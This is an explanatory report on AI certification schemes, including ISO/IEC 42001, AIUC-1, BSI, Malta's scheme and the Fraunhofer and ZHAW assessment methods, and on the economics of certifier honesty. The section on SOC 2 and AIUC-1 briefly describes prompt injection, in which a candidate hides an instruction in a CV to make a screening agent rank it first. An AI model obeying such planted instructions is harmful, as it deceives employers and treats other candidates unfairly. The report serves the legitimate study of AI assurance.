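A rule might require the CV-screening vendor's software to shortlist equally qualified men and women at similar rates. The vendor could comply with an adjustment that lowers the ranking of everyone who took two years off to look after a parent, in which case the software would be correctly certified but still unfair.

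Cihon and colleagues recommend criteria tailored to particular circumstances, attention to side effects, and advice from a wide range of stakeholders. They also want schemes to rely less on rigid rules and more on changing the applicant's culture, so that its staff do the right thing in cases the rules don't cover. But an assessor can check a rule about shortlisting rates much more reliably than a company's culture. Looser criteria may therefore bring a scheme closer to its purpose while making wrongly granted certificates more common.

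The researchers' own ratings suggest that linking means to ends is the harder problem. None of the four types of AI certification they rated scored above "medium" for it. For linking symbol to substance, self-certification of systems scored "low", while third-party certification of systems scored "high" in their summary table but "medium" in their discussion. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on seven programmes and proposals, some of which had not started.

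### Process and outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues made a more ambitious case in a July 2026 paper for the Digital Trust Council, which advocates certification. They distinguish *responsible* AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from *trustworthy* AI, which concerns real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. Drivers trust a car because it has passed tests and performs safely on the road, not only because the factory followed good practice.

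According to the paper, the market does not reward trustworthy AI because of three gaps. The first is the lemons problem. Buyers cannot tell which claims are true, so they discount all of them equally, and a company cannot charge more for its safety teams and testing. Investors have the same difficulty. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

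The next gap is that evaluators mostly test a model's outputs before release, not what happens to people once an organisation uses the system. The last gap is that existing tools measure the harm a system avoids but not the benefit it delivers. The authors compared ten instruments, including laws, standards, a benchmark and a consumer label, and found that none required evidence of benefit to the people a system serves. They argue that because the market cannot reward what nobody can measure, the gaps reinforce one another.

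The lemons argument supports any sufficiently accurate certificate, whether it covers processes or outcomes. Outcomes are closer to what buyers and the public care about, so certifying them would reduce means-ends decoupling. But evidence of outcomes comes too late to solve the selection problem. An employer wants to know whether the software is fair before buying it, and the vendor of a new system has no record of outcomes to show. The paper proposes a tiered certificate. The lowest tier relies on evidence that many companies already produce, and higher tiers require stronger evidence of outcomes.

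The proposal cites successful examples from other fields, such as SOC 2, an American auditing standard for data security that became almost compulsory for suppliers because large customers began to ask for it. A less favorable example is TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites a study which found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

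### Should a certificate also attest benefit?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the higher tiers to require evidence that a system does good. They fear that companies will otherwise treat the minimum standard as the goal. They add that a technology with known risks is worth deploying only if it also brings a clear benefit. That reasoning is sound about deployment, since CV-screening software that harms nobody but selects candidates no better than chance is not worth buying. But it does not follow that a certifier should attest to the benefit.

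Buyers can observe some benefits for themselves. An employer soon knows whether hiring software saves its recruiters time, and needs no certifier to confirm it. Certificates are more useful for benefits to other people, such as more interviews for good candidates from unusual backgrounds. These benefits are much harder to measure, because the assessor would have to compare the results with what recruiters would have done without the software, and nobody finds out how well the rejected candidates would have performed in the job.

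People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. A faster rejection may please the employer but mean little to the candidate. The paper proposes that affected communities should help define benefit. This would make the definition more legitimate but probably less comparable across systems, and the paper also requires comparable results.

The paper plays down the practical difficulty by noting that leading AI companies already hold much of the necessary evidence. But the evidence it lists, such as safety evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, mostly concerns risk, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that no mature, widely adopted set of measures for benefit exists. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends that a certificate contain only claims about what can feasibly be known given the state of the science. The general claim that a system "does more good than harm" does not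 meet that standard today, though a narrower claim might, such as that in a trial with named employers the software halved the time to a shortlist without widening the gap between men and women.

### Would disclosure be enough?

If the problem is that buyers lack information, companies could publish it, and there is a theoretical argument that they would do so voluntarily. Autor explains it using a market for paintings in which sellers can get a free and reliable appraisal. Sellers of above-average paintings have theirs appraised. Buyers conclude that the remaining paintings are below average and offer less for them, so the sellers of the best remaining paintings get appraisals too. This continues until only the owner of the worst painting has no reason to get one. Economists call this "unraveling", and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat its failure to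 happen in practice as one of the main puzzles in their field.

The argument holds only if buyers can believe what sellers disclose. In Autor's example they can, because an appraiser has checked it. The argument therefore supports disclosure combined with verification, which is close to certification. If sellers describe their own paintings and no one checks, owners of worthless paintings will claim to have masterpieces, and the lemons problem will return.

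Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company which documents its system's limitations also gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of its weaknesses. A risk that the company recorded but did not fix can do it more damage than one it never mentioned, and a competitor that discloses nothing avoids this damage. Certification lets the company show its weaknesses to an assessor in confidence and publish only the result.

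Companies' behaviour is consistent with this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI developers on what they disclose, reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index suggests that these companies may want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. The averages do not show why companies disclosed less, and they also depend on which companies the index covers each year.

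The case for public disclosure over confidential certification is stronger if the law requires every company to disclose, because candid companies are then no longer the only ones revealing their weaknesses. Disclosure also gives researchers and journalists details that a pass or fail result leaves out, including some that could expose a careless certifier. Confidential assessment protects candid applicants, but the public then has to trust the certifier.

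### Does certification merely move trust to the certifier?

A buyer who cannot judge a vendor may be no better at judging the certifier. Akerlof noted that a certifying institution has to be credible, and gave the example of capable students whose prospects suffer because employers do not trust their schools. Shifting trust from vendors to a certifier still helps, because one certifier is easier to monitor than a hundred vendors. There is also an economic reason to expect the certifier to be more honest than the vendors.

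*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take a bribe to exaggerate a product's quality. Buyers find out the true quality after using the product, and never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe today against all its future fees. A producer that vouches for its own goods faces a similar choice, but has only its own future sales to lose.

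In the model, m producers take turns to sell one product per period, with a quality anywhere from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they believe the quality to be. A producer with a worthless product gains 1 if it lies and claims top quality. If it stays honest, it can expect 1/2 each time its turn comes round again. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. Honesty pays if

δᵐ / (2 − 2δᵐ) ≥ 1, which means δᵐ ≥ 2/3.

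With ten producers, δ must be at least 0.96, so only very patient producers stay honest. A certifier that serves all ten can earn a fee in every period. If inspections are free and a bribe is worth its full amount to the certifier, Strausz's formula requires a δ of only about 0.85, however many producers there are. When δ lies between 0.85 and 0.96, buyers can trust the certifier but not the producers. The certifier can take only one bribe at a time, and taking it would lose the certifier all ten producers' future business.

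By the same logic, certifiers are more likely to stay honest if fees are high and one certifier dominates, since competitors would divide the future business that each would want to protect. Akerlof warned that institutions that counteract the lemons problem can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

The assumption that buyers discover the truth after use is a bigger difficulty for AI. An employer may use biased software for years without noticing, and can never see from outside whether the vendor tested it properly. The certifier's reputation is therefore hardly at risk for credence and Potemkin attributes, the ones for which buyers most need a certificate. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models certification of environmental quality, another credence attribute, and concludes that certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about social welfare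 than about profit.

If reputation is too weak to keep a certifier honest, other pressures have to. Jahn and colleagues describe a certifier weighing how carefully to inspect. A thorough inspection costs more, and a strict one may drive the client to a more lenient competitor, but a careless inspection will damage the certifier if someone exposes it. This suggests four ways to improve inspections: increase the certifier's liability, make its mistakes public, reduce its dependence on individual clients, and make inspections cheaper.

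A certifier's expected penalty for negligence is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of being held liable and the size of the fine. A large fine achieves little if discovery is unlikely. Discovery was unlikely in most food schemes in 2004, because accreditation was largely a formality and did not include supervision of the certifiers' actual work.

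## Which certification schemes have been proposed, and what became of them?

A certificate can separate careful vendors from careless ones only if vendors apply for it and buyers ask for it. In May 2021, Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI certification programmes and proposals that they considered largely representative of the field. Only two were in operation, and one of those had no applicants.

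The other was Elements of AI, an online course backed by the Finnish government. More than 500,000 people had signed up. Participants earn a certificate by completing at least 90% of the exercises and scoring at least 50% on those they attempt. The certificate shows that a person has learned the basics, so it cannot help an employer judge CV-screening software. Schemes for certifying systems and companies struggled much more at first.

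### Australia's Turing Certificate

In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a certificate named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He based it partly on Fairtrade, the label for goods such as coffee whose producers receive better terms. Independent auditors would examine each company that volunteered, its development processes and the finished AI system. Finkel intended the certificate for low-risk systems and expected consumers and government purchasers to create the demand.

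Cihon and colleagues liked that the Australian proposal assessed both a vendor's procedures and its product. A vendor of CV-screening software, for example, would have had to show that the software worked and that its procedures could produce more good software. But the proposal relied on standards for trustworthy AI that nobody had set, so auditors had no criteria to apply. Cihon and colleagues found no public discussion of the proposal after 2019, and Australia never enacted it.

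### Malta's state scheme

Malta's government opened a voluntary certification scheme for AI systems in summer 2020 under the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a regulator created for this and similar programmes. The authority reviewed each application, and an accredited auditor confirmed the result. Each certificate covered one system in one use. Applicants had to describe how they developed and maintained the system, how they governed the company and how they complied with Malta's ethical framework for AI. They also had to name a responsible administrator and disclose parts of their ethical compliance in the terms of service.

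Most systems needed two extra software features. A "harness" had to keep the system safe when it failed in specified ways. In CV-screening software, for example, the harness might stop the ranking and send all applications to a recruiter if the software could not read a file. A "forensic node" had to log the system's activity and store the log physically in Malta, so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

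By May 2021 nobody had applied, but the scheme was less than a year old and it was too early to judge it. Vendors had little incentive to apply, because they had to build and maintain two features for a mark that few buyers outside Malta would recognise. Cihon and colleagues had rated the scheme as highly feasible because a dedicated regulator ran it, but a government's readiness to certify does not ensure that vendors will want certificates.

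### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was developing the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) at the time of the review. Developers would follow a checklist of recommendations on transparency, accountability and bias, and an organisation other than the IEEE would assess their applications for a quality mark. The IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify what applicants wrote. Cihon and colleagues advised it to require audits or build consumer demand, and to award a separate mark for each of the three subjects, because a single mark could hide a weakness in one of them.

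ECPAIS became IEEE CertifAIEd, which added privacy to the three original subjects. In their 2026 comparison of governance instruments, Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe it as structured third-party assurance and see it as progress towards measuring positive impact. They question whether companies have enough incentive to adopt it and whether it would work on a large scale.

### The German proposals

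KI.NRW, the AI competence platform of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, published *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 as a basis for certification. The white paper proposed six areas for auditors to examine: autonomy and control, fairness, transparency, reliability, security, and privacy. The Fraunhofer research institute that did much of this work turned the areas into a detailed assessment catalogue in 2021.

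A year after the white paper, Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the German research ministry had set up, published *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (2020). To avoid imposing the cost of certification on harmless products, the network graded the need for certification by a system's criticality, which depends on the harm the system could do and on how far the people affected can avoid or override it. A music recommender scores low because it can do little harm and listeners can ignore its suggestions, while CV-screening software scores much higher because it can keep someone from getting a job and candidates can't opt out.

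The network also split the criteria into minimum ones, which every certified system would have to meet, and voluntary ones, which vendors could choose to meet and advertise. This partly addresses the worry that companies treat a minimum standard as the goal. It also makes the certificate harder to interpret, because a buyer has to know which voluntary criteria the vendor chose.

Germany was still working on a common assessment method in 2026. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI in July and invited comments until the end of August.

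The European Commission's 2020 white paper used a similar division by risk. Cihon and colleagues read it as proposing compulsory third-party certification for high-risk AI and a voluntary label, based on self-certification, for everything else. The resulting AI Act regulates high-risk systems, but instead of the label it encourages voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.

### How promising did each type look?

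Cihon and colleagues sorted the seven programmes into four types and rated each type on feasibility, accuracy and effectiveness. Feasibility is how easily someone could run such a scheme. Accuracy is whether the certificate matches actual practice, and effectiveness is whether the certified practices achieve the scheme's goals.

| Type of scheme | Feasibility | Accuracy | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
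| Self-certification of systems | High | Low | Medium |
| Third-party certification of systems | Medium | High in the summary table, medium in the text | Medium |
| Third-party certification of individuals | Medium | Low | Low |
| Third-party certification of organisations | Medium | High | Medium |

Third-party certification of systems has two ratings because it is uncertain how well it works. Independent assessors can check a vendor's claims, but actual schemes may fall short on both assessment and enforcement. Certification of organisations has a high rating because auditors already know how to examine companies, and companies know what auditors expect. Certificates for individuals did badly because technical knowledge dates quickly, moral character is hard to test, and the courses had no continuing checks.

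The researchers based these judgements on the literature about other industries, public documents and three interviews. Most of the programmes had not certified anything, so there were no error rates to measure. The ratings also leave out demand, and the problem in Malta was a lack of it.

### Current certificates for systems

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, developed its TRUSTED AI scheme with machine-learning researchers at the Johannes Kepler University Linz, and its own auditors carry out the assessments. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) described an audit catalogue covering secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. The catalogue at first applied only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. That excluded chatbots and, under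 the AI Act's classification, CV-screening software, which counts as high-risk.

TÜV Austria's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) promotes a framework named TRUSTIFAI as a way for companies to obtain independent certification while regulatory requirements increase. The release shows that the certification is on offer, but it doesn't include how many systems have passed or failed.

The Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, certifies digital services, whether or not they use AI. It has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and the inspection company SGS does the audits. This breadth suits consumers, who may care whether an insurance website is honest with them but not how much machine learning it uses. However, a service could earn the label for qualities that have little to do with its AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues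 consider it the only one of their ten instruments with a recognised consumer mark that has documented value in procurement, but they do not report how many services hold it.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which publishes standards and also certifies companies, launched three schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models (LLMs) and product risk management, as reported by Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. They differ in what a vendor gets at the end:

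- **Biometrics.** BSI assesses high-risk biometric systems against the AI Act, in support of the CE mark that gives products access to the European market. Its accreditation for this work, according to BSI, covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by physical or behavioural attributes.
- **LLMs.** BSI tests an LLM that a company has adapted for its own use against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose.
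- **Risk management.** BSI examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product, using recognised risk frameworks.

BSI's service catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, labels the LLM and risk-management offers "Assessment" and reserves "Get Certified" for others, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The difference matters because an assessment can result in a report that the vendor keeps private. The catalogue gives no pass marks, periods of validity or number of clients.

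An older BSI service, which does carry the "Get Certified" label, verifies a vendor's claims about its system's performance, bias and robustness. The value of the result depends largely on which claims the vendor chooses. A CV-screening vendor might ask BSI to verify that its software reads 99% of CV formats correctly, but make no claim about how it handles CVs from women who took time off.

### ISO/IEC 42001

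In 2021 Cihon and colleagues noted that the field had no certificates for managing AI processes, although ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment were common in other industries. ISO and IEC filled that gap in December 2023 with ISO/IEC 42001. To get this certificate, an organisation sets up an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI work.

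An accredited certification body then audits it in two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then examine whether it works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

The American accreditation body ANAB and its Dutch and British counterparts have accredited BSI to issue the certificate. Holders include Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, and the American accounting firm KPMG.

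### AIUC-1 for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents in 2025. Agents act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending emails or changing files, so they can do damage that a system that only ranks CVs can't. The certificate's requirements fall under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Lovable (2026), a coding company whose product has the certificate, counts 51 requirements.

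Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Auditors include BSI and the American firm Schellman, the first that AIUC accredited. Fin, a company that sells an AI agent for customer service, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months.

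AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools, data and settings belong to it. If a CV-screening vendor sold one agent that answered candidates' questions and another that rejected candidates, it could certify only the first and advertise the certification next to both. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

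He also points out that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, grants the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate qualifies vendors to buy. Cihon and colleagues had a similar concern about a planned Danish label for companies, where one organisation, funded by fees, would set the criteria, review applications and conduct the audits. AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them careful, because they would have to pay if certified agents caused losses. That argument is reasonable for losses the policies cover, but much weaker for harm to people who hold no policy and may never find out about it, such as candidates whom an agent wrongly rejects.

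No total count of certificates is available, but AIUC-1 has found customers. Lovable announced its certificate in July 2026. KPMG (2026) followed in August with one for its agent platform aIQ Capture, which underwent more than 900 technical tests, though buyers can learn little from that number without the pass mark and the results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation for computer security, had added AIUC-1 in June to its STAR registry, where corporate customers can look up a provider's credentials.

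In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The joint offer combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's data-security standard, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A SOC 2 report covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (*A new frontier*, Journal of Accountancy).

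SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover different risks. For an agent that screens CVs, SOC 2 would address whether the vendor has controls to keep outsiders from stealing candidates' data. AIUC-1 would address whether a candidate could hide an instruction in a CV that makes the agent rank it first, which is called prompt injection. The partnership also gives AIUC access to a standard that large customers already request from their suppliers, whereas Malta's scheme lacked such demand.

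### The comparison of ten instruments

Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose the ten instruments in their comparison to represent the major categories of AI governance. Besides three certification schemes, the sample includes the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, UNESCO and OECD guidance, the American risk-management framework, a Canadian government assessment tool, a safety benchmark and a set of corporate tools. They rated each one "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. The text mentions eight dimensions, but the published table has seven. The three certification schemes scored as follows:

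| Dimension | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | Digital Trust Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on people | None | Partial | Partial |
| Measurement | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Assurance | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Coverage of the system's life cycle | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Signal to the market | None | Partial | Strong |
| Credibility | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy with those affected | Partial | Partial | Partial |

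The main finding is that none of the ten instruments combines sound governance, enforceable risk controls, independently verified evidence of benefit and a tiered mark that buyers can use. None scored "strong" on impact. Six scored "none" on signalling to the market, and only the Digital Trust Label scored "strong".

The ratings fit the Digital Trust Council's case for a new certificate, but some are open to dispute. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "none" as a market signal, yet companies announce their certification, presumably because they expect customers to care. The rating makes more sense if a signal has to let buyers compare the trustworthiness of two AI systems, since a certificate about management can't do that. The finding about benefit counts as a defect only for those who think certifiers should attest to benefit.

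In the comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 did best on life-cycle coverage, because a management system can cover everything from design to retirement. The two schemes focused more closely on a product or service did better on measurement and on signalling to the market.

### Why certificates for organisations have spread faster

There is only indirect evidence that organisational certificates have spread faster than system certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard with several accreditation bodies and competing certifiers, whereas most system schemes depend on a single provider and are known mainly from that provider's announcements. AIUC-1 comes closest to an exception, but it too relies partly on an audit of the company's policies and processes.

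One reason is that certifiers could adapt existing methods. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the process for ISO/IEC 42001 resembles that for other ISO certificates, such as ISO 27001 for information security. A firm that already audits security management can therefore reuse much of its method, and its clients can reuse some of their paperwork. Schemes for AI systems still lack a common pattern. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), an international guide to building such schemes, was a draft open for comments until November 2026.

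Organisational certificates are also cheaper to maintain. Over three years, a company with ten AI agents would need one two-stage audit and two surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001, however often it changed its agents. Certifying each agent separately under AIUC-1 would require 30 annual audits and about 120 rounds of technical tests. The extra work provides information about each agent, but the company pays for it, and many customers may be satisfied with the cheaper certificate.

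The risk of failure also differs between certificates. A company that lacks a procedure for handling complaints can write one, train its staff and show the auditor the records, whereas a company whose software ranks women too low may have to retrain the software, with no guarantee of success. Applicants that can choose between certificates will tend to prefer the one they can be sure of getting.

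Cihon and colleagues recommended that certification schemes emphasise human and institutional factors because organisations change more slowly than AI systems, and they expected technical criteria to become outdated quickly. A sensible division of responsibilities, for example, can outlast several generations of models. But the most durable criteria are also the least directly related to how a particular system affects a particular candidate.

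### What a buyer may wrongly infer

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation, so a vendor's certificate does not cover its CV-screening software, although an employer may take it as proof that the software works. At most, the auditor has seen records of the vendor's own tests. Sensiba, an American audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, similarly associates ISO/IEC 42001 with "high-level AI governance" and AIUC-1 with the security of the AI agents themselves.

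Organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 do not all apply the same controls, and their choices may differ considerably. BSI (2026), which compares the standard with the AI Act's requirements for quality management, describes the standard's requirements as set at the level of processes, with controls that the organisation can select. The organisation has to justify its selection in a "statement of applicability", which a buyer can ask to see.

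The same comparison shows why the certificate does not prove compliance with European law. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design, verify and validate each system, and a separate European standard, EN 18286, is in preparation for that purpose.

People can also mistake a product's certificate for one that covers the whole company. KPMG headlined the announcement of its AIUC-1 certificate by calling itself the first of the "Big Four" accounting firms with a certified AI capability, but the certificate covers only one KPMG agent, aIQ Capture. A client that uses another KPMG agent would need separate evidence for it.

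## How is an AI system assessed for a certificate?

Assessing an AI system means turning general criteria into questions about one product, gathering evidence on each, and giving the certifier a basis for a decision. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and CertX, a Swiss certification company, have published the steps of one scheme for doing this, which they developed between November 2022 and December 2024, according to ZHAW's project record, *certAInty*. ZHAW's *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems* reports that CertX already bases its assessments of AI products on the scheme. SGS (2024), which audits for the Digital Trust Label, announced in December 2024 that it was buying CertX, which had a team of ten.

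*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of requirements derived from 38 laws, standards and guidelines. An "objective" is what the applicant has to achieve, and a "means of compliance" is something the applicant does or produces to achieve it. The counts in *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) add up to 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the objectives, reliability for 36 and safety for only two. This version did not yet cover fairness or privacy, so it could not have shown that CV-screening software was fair. A later project poster, *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025), lists fairness among the properties covered but does not give the objectives for it.

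### Drawing the boundary

Before testing anything, the assessor and the applicant have to agree on what the system is and what it is for. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the English version of the Fraunhofer institute's assessment catalogue, has a questionnaire for this. The applicant describes the system's task, inputs and outputs, who operates or supervises it, where it should not be used, and whether it keeps learning after release.

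The system under assessment includes more than the trained model. In a self-driving car, it includes the software that checks the pedestrian detector's output for consistency, but not the route planner. For the CV-screening vendor, it would include the module that converts PDF files into text, because if that module garbles two-column CVs, the ranking will be wrong however good the model is.

The ZHAW team also has applicants define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work. The definition distinguishes ordinary inputs, difficult but expected inputs, and inputs the system was never meant to handle. The domain determines the tests, so an applicant that leaves out snow avoids the snow tests, which is a problem for buyers in places where it snows.

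### Grading the risk

Under the ZHAW scheme, the applicant rates its own system as minimal, limited or high risk, using the categories of the EU's AI Act, and the certifier verifies the rating. A higher rating brings a stricter assessment.

Fraunhofer's method grades risk separately for each of the six areas in the KI.NRW white paper, such as fairness and reliability. The catalogue calls these areas "dimensions". Each gets a low, medium or high "protection requirement", depending on the damage a failure could do. The assessment skips any dimension rated low, so it can usually leave out fairness for software that predicts machine failures in a factory. Reliability can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues reason that if a system's errors did no harm, a program that gave random answers could replace it. CV-screening software would probably rate high for fairness, since the catalogue's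 examples of high include university admissions and automated lending.

For each remaining dimension, the applicant analyses the risks in more detail. Under fairness, it has to name the groups that the system might treat badly. The catalogue's standard list follows German equal-treatment law and covers ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity. The applicant is supposed to add any other group that the particular use puts at risk, such as people who took two years off work to look after a parent. If neither the applicant nor the assessor thinks of these carers, nobody will test how the software ranks them.

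### One requirement from principle to verdict

The certifier then copies the generic ZHAW scheme into a project for the applicant in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and adapts it to the system. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024) illustrate the next steps with a system that finds seven types of vehicle in photographs of building sites, drawn from public collections. They call the case hypothetical, though Forster and colleagues later count it among the scheme's real-world tests.

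| Stage | Building-site example |
|---|---|
| Principle | Reliability |
| Objective | Define metrics for the system's performance in ordinary conditions |
| Criterion | Average precision above 90% across the seven vehicle types |
| Method | Run the model on about 650 photographs that it did not see in training |
| Measured value | 87% |
| Verdict | None stated; the result is about three points short of the goal |

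Precision is the share of the system's detections that are correct. If it labels 100 objects as excavators and 94 of them are, its precision for excavators is 94%. The researchers "arbitrarily set" the goal of 90% because they wanted to demonstrate an assessment rather than build the best possible detector.

Of the 12,963 photographs, 85% were used to train the model, 10% to check its progress and 5% for the final test. Training continued until average precision on the progress-check photographs settled above 90%. On the final test, the published figures for the seven types average 87%. An applicant that reported only the first result would have appeared to meet the goal.

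Precision for mobile cranes was below the average, at 75%, and the system missed about four in ten of them. Mobile cranes made up 3% of the vehicles, so the test set contained roughly 23, too few for an accurate estimate. Missed vehicles do not lower precision, so if the system's purpose were to warn workers of approaching vehicles, the applicant would need a separate goal for recall, the share of actual vehicles that the system finds.

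A careful assessor would also have questioned the results table. It gives two summary scores for each vehicle type. The first counts a detection only if its position matches the vehicle's actual position fairly closely, and the second averages results under this standard and stricter ones. The second score should never be higher than the first, but it is for six of the seven types. Swapping the labels would not fix the problem, because the scores for the seventh type would then be wrong.

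Read literally, the objective requires the applicant to define metrics, state the performance it expects and justify its choice of metrics. An applicant can do all three and still miss its own goal, so the system could still be certified despite falling three points short, depending on other objectives and on the certifier's judgement.

A second objective concerns difficult conditions and requires the applicant to define target ranges. Billeter and colleagues digitally added camera noise, blur, snow, fog, rain, sand and dust to the photographs, with five severity levels for each kind of weather. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they combined several disturbances. They left defining the target ranges, based on these results, as a next step, so the objective remained unmet.

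Denzel and colleagues used a different example, a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. It was right 71% of the time with mild camera noise and 68% of the time with stronger noise combined with changes in brightness. Its confidence also became less reliable, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 10 to 21 percentage points. The paper sets no goal for accuracy, so an assessor cannot reach a verdict from these numbers either. The margin of error in the worst case was 35 points in each direction, which would have made it hard to judge the model against almost any goal.

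### What it means that the applicant helps to set the target

Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal pass marks, because a number that suits one system would be too lax or too strict for another. Their example is the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. A German standardisation roadmap suggested a score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for doctors' letters. Under the catalogue, the applicant chooses a metric and a target range and justifies both for the intended use. An assessor then judges whether the justification is sound.

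There are good reasons to let applicants propose their own targets. They usually know the use better than the assessor does, for many systems no standard prescribes a number, and experts disagree about which metrics are right, especially for fairness. But the certificate then confirms that a system met a target its maker proposed. One CV-screening vendor might accept a gap of two percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, and another might accept a gap of eight. If both convince their assessors, both get the same certificate, and an employer can compare the products only by looking up the targets.

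An applicant that sees its test results before setting its targets can set them just below those results and write the justification afterwards. An assessor can prevent this by having the applicant commit to the targets before the final test.

A newer German standard gives the applicant less discretion. OECD's *MISSION KI* describes this voluntary standard of November 2025, which draws partly on the Fraunhofer catalogue and covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The standard grades evidence from A to D, and the protection requirement determines the minimum grade, which is A when the requirement is high. However, the organisation normally assesses itself and rates its own protection requirement, so it could still make the standard easier to meet by understating the possible harm.

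No matter who sets the targets, outsiders can check them only if the assessment catalogue is public. Fraunhofer's catalogue is public, but TÜV Austria's was not when Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) wrote *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*.

### Documents, tests and processes

Fraunhofer's catalogue specifies for each safeguard whether the applicant must supply a document, a test report, a description of a process or some combination. The ZHAW scheme divides evidence in nearly the same way.

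**Documents** show what the applicant decided and why. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that, for high-risk systems under the Act, they must cover the intended purpose, design, data sources, testing methods and risk management. They can show, for example, that a vendor trained its CV-screening software on ten years of one company's hiring decisions, which testing would not reveal directly. But documents cannot prove that the software behaves as described. A dishonest applicant could describe a better version than the one it sells, leave out failed tests, or quote an average that hides poor results for one group.

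Autischer and colleagues learned how much an assessor can do with documents when they tried to certify EmoPy, free software that recognises emotions in faces. The art installation RIOT used it to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. Nobody was developing EmoPy any more, so the researchers worked from its code, articles about it and answers from its former developers, and could list faults but not fix them.

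*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the software and assessed it again using the Fraunhofer catalogue. The original data contained too little information about people's age and race to assess fairness, so they switched to data that had enough. Technical tests then revealed inconsistent performance that had not been apparent from the documentation. After improvements, the system met the reliability and fairness criteria they had examined. Because the researchers both developed and assessed the system, they could fix problems easily, but the result has no outside confirmation.

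**Tests** show how a system behaves on particular inputs. An applicant that runs its own tests can choose easy examples, let test cases get into the training data, repeat the test until it gets a good result, or submit a version tuned for the test. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore give an assessment a higher level of assurance if the assessor runs tests instead of relying on the developer's reports. For the CV-screening software, an assessor could write new pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap and compare the scores.

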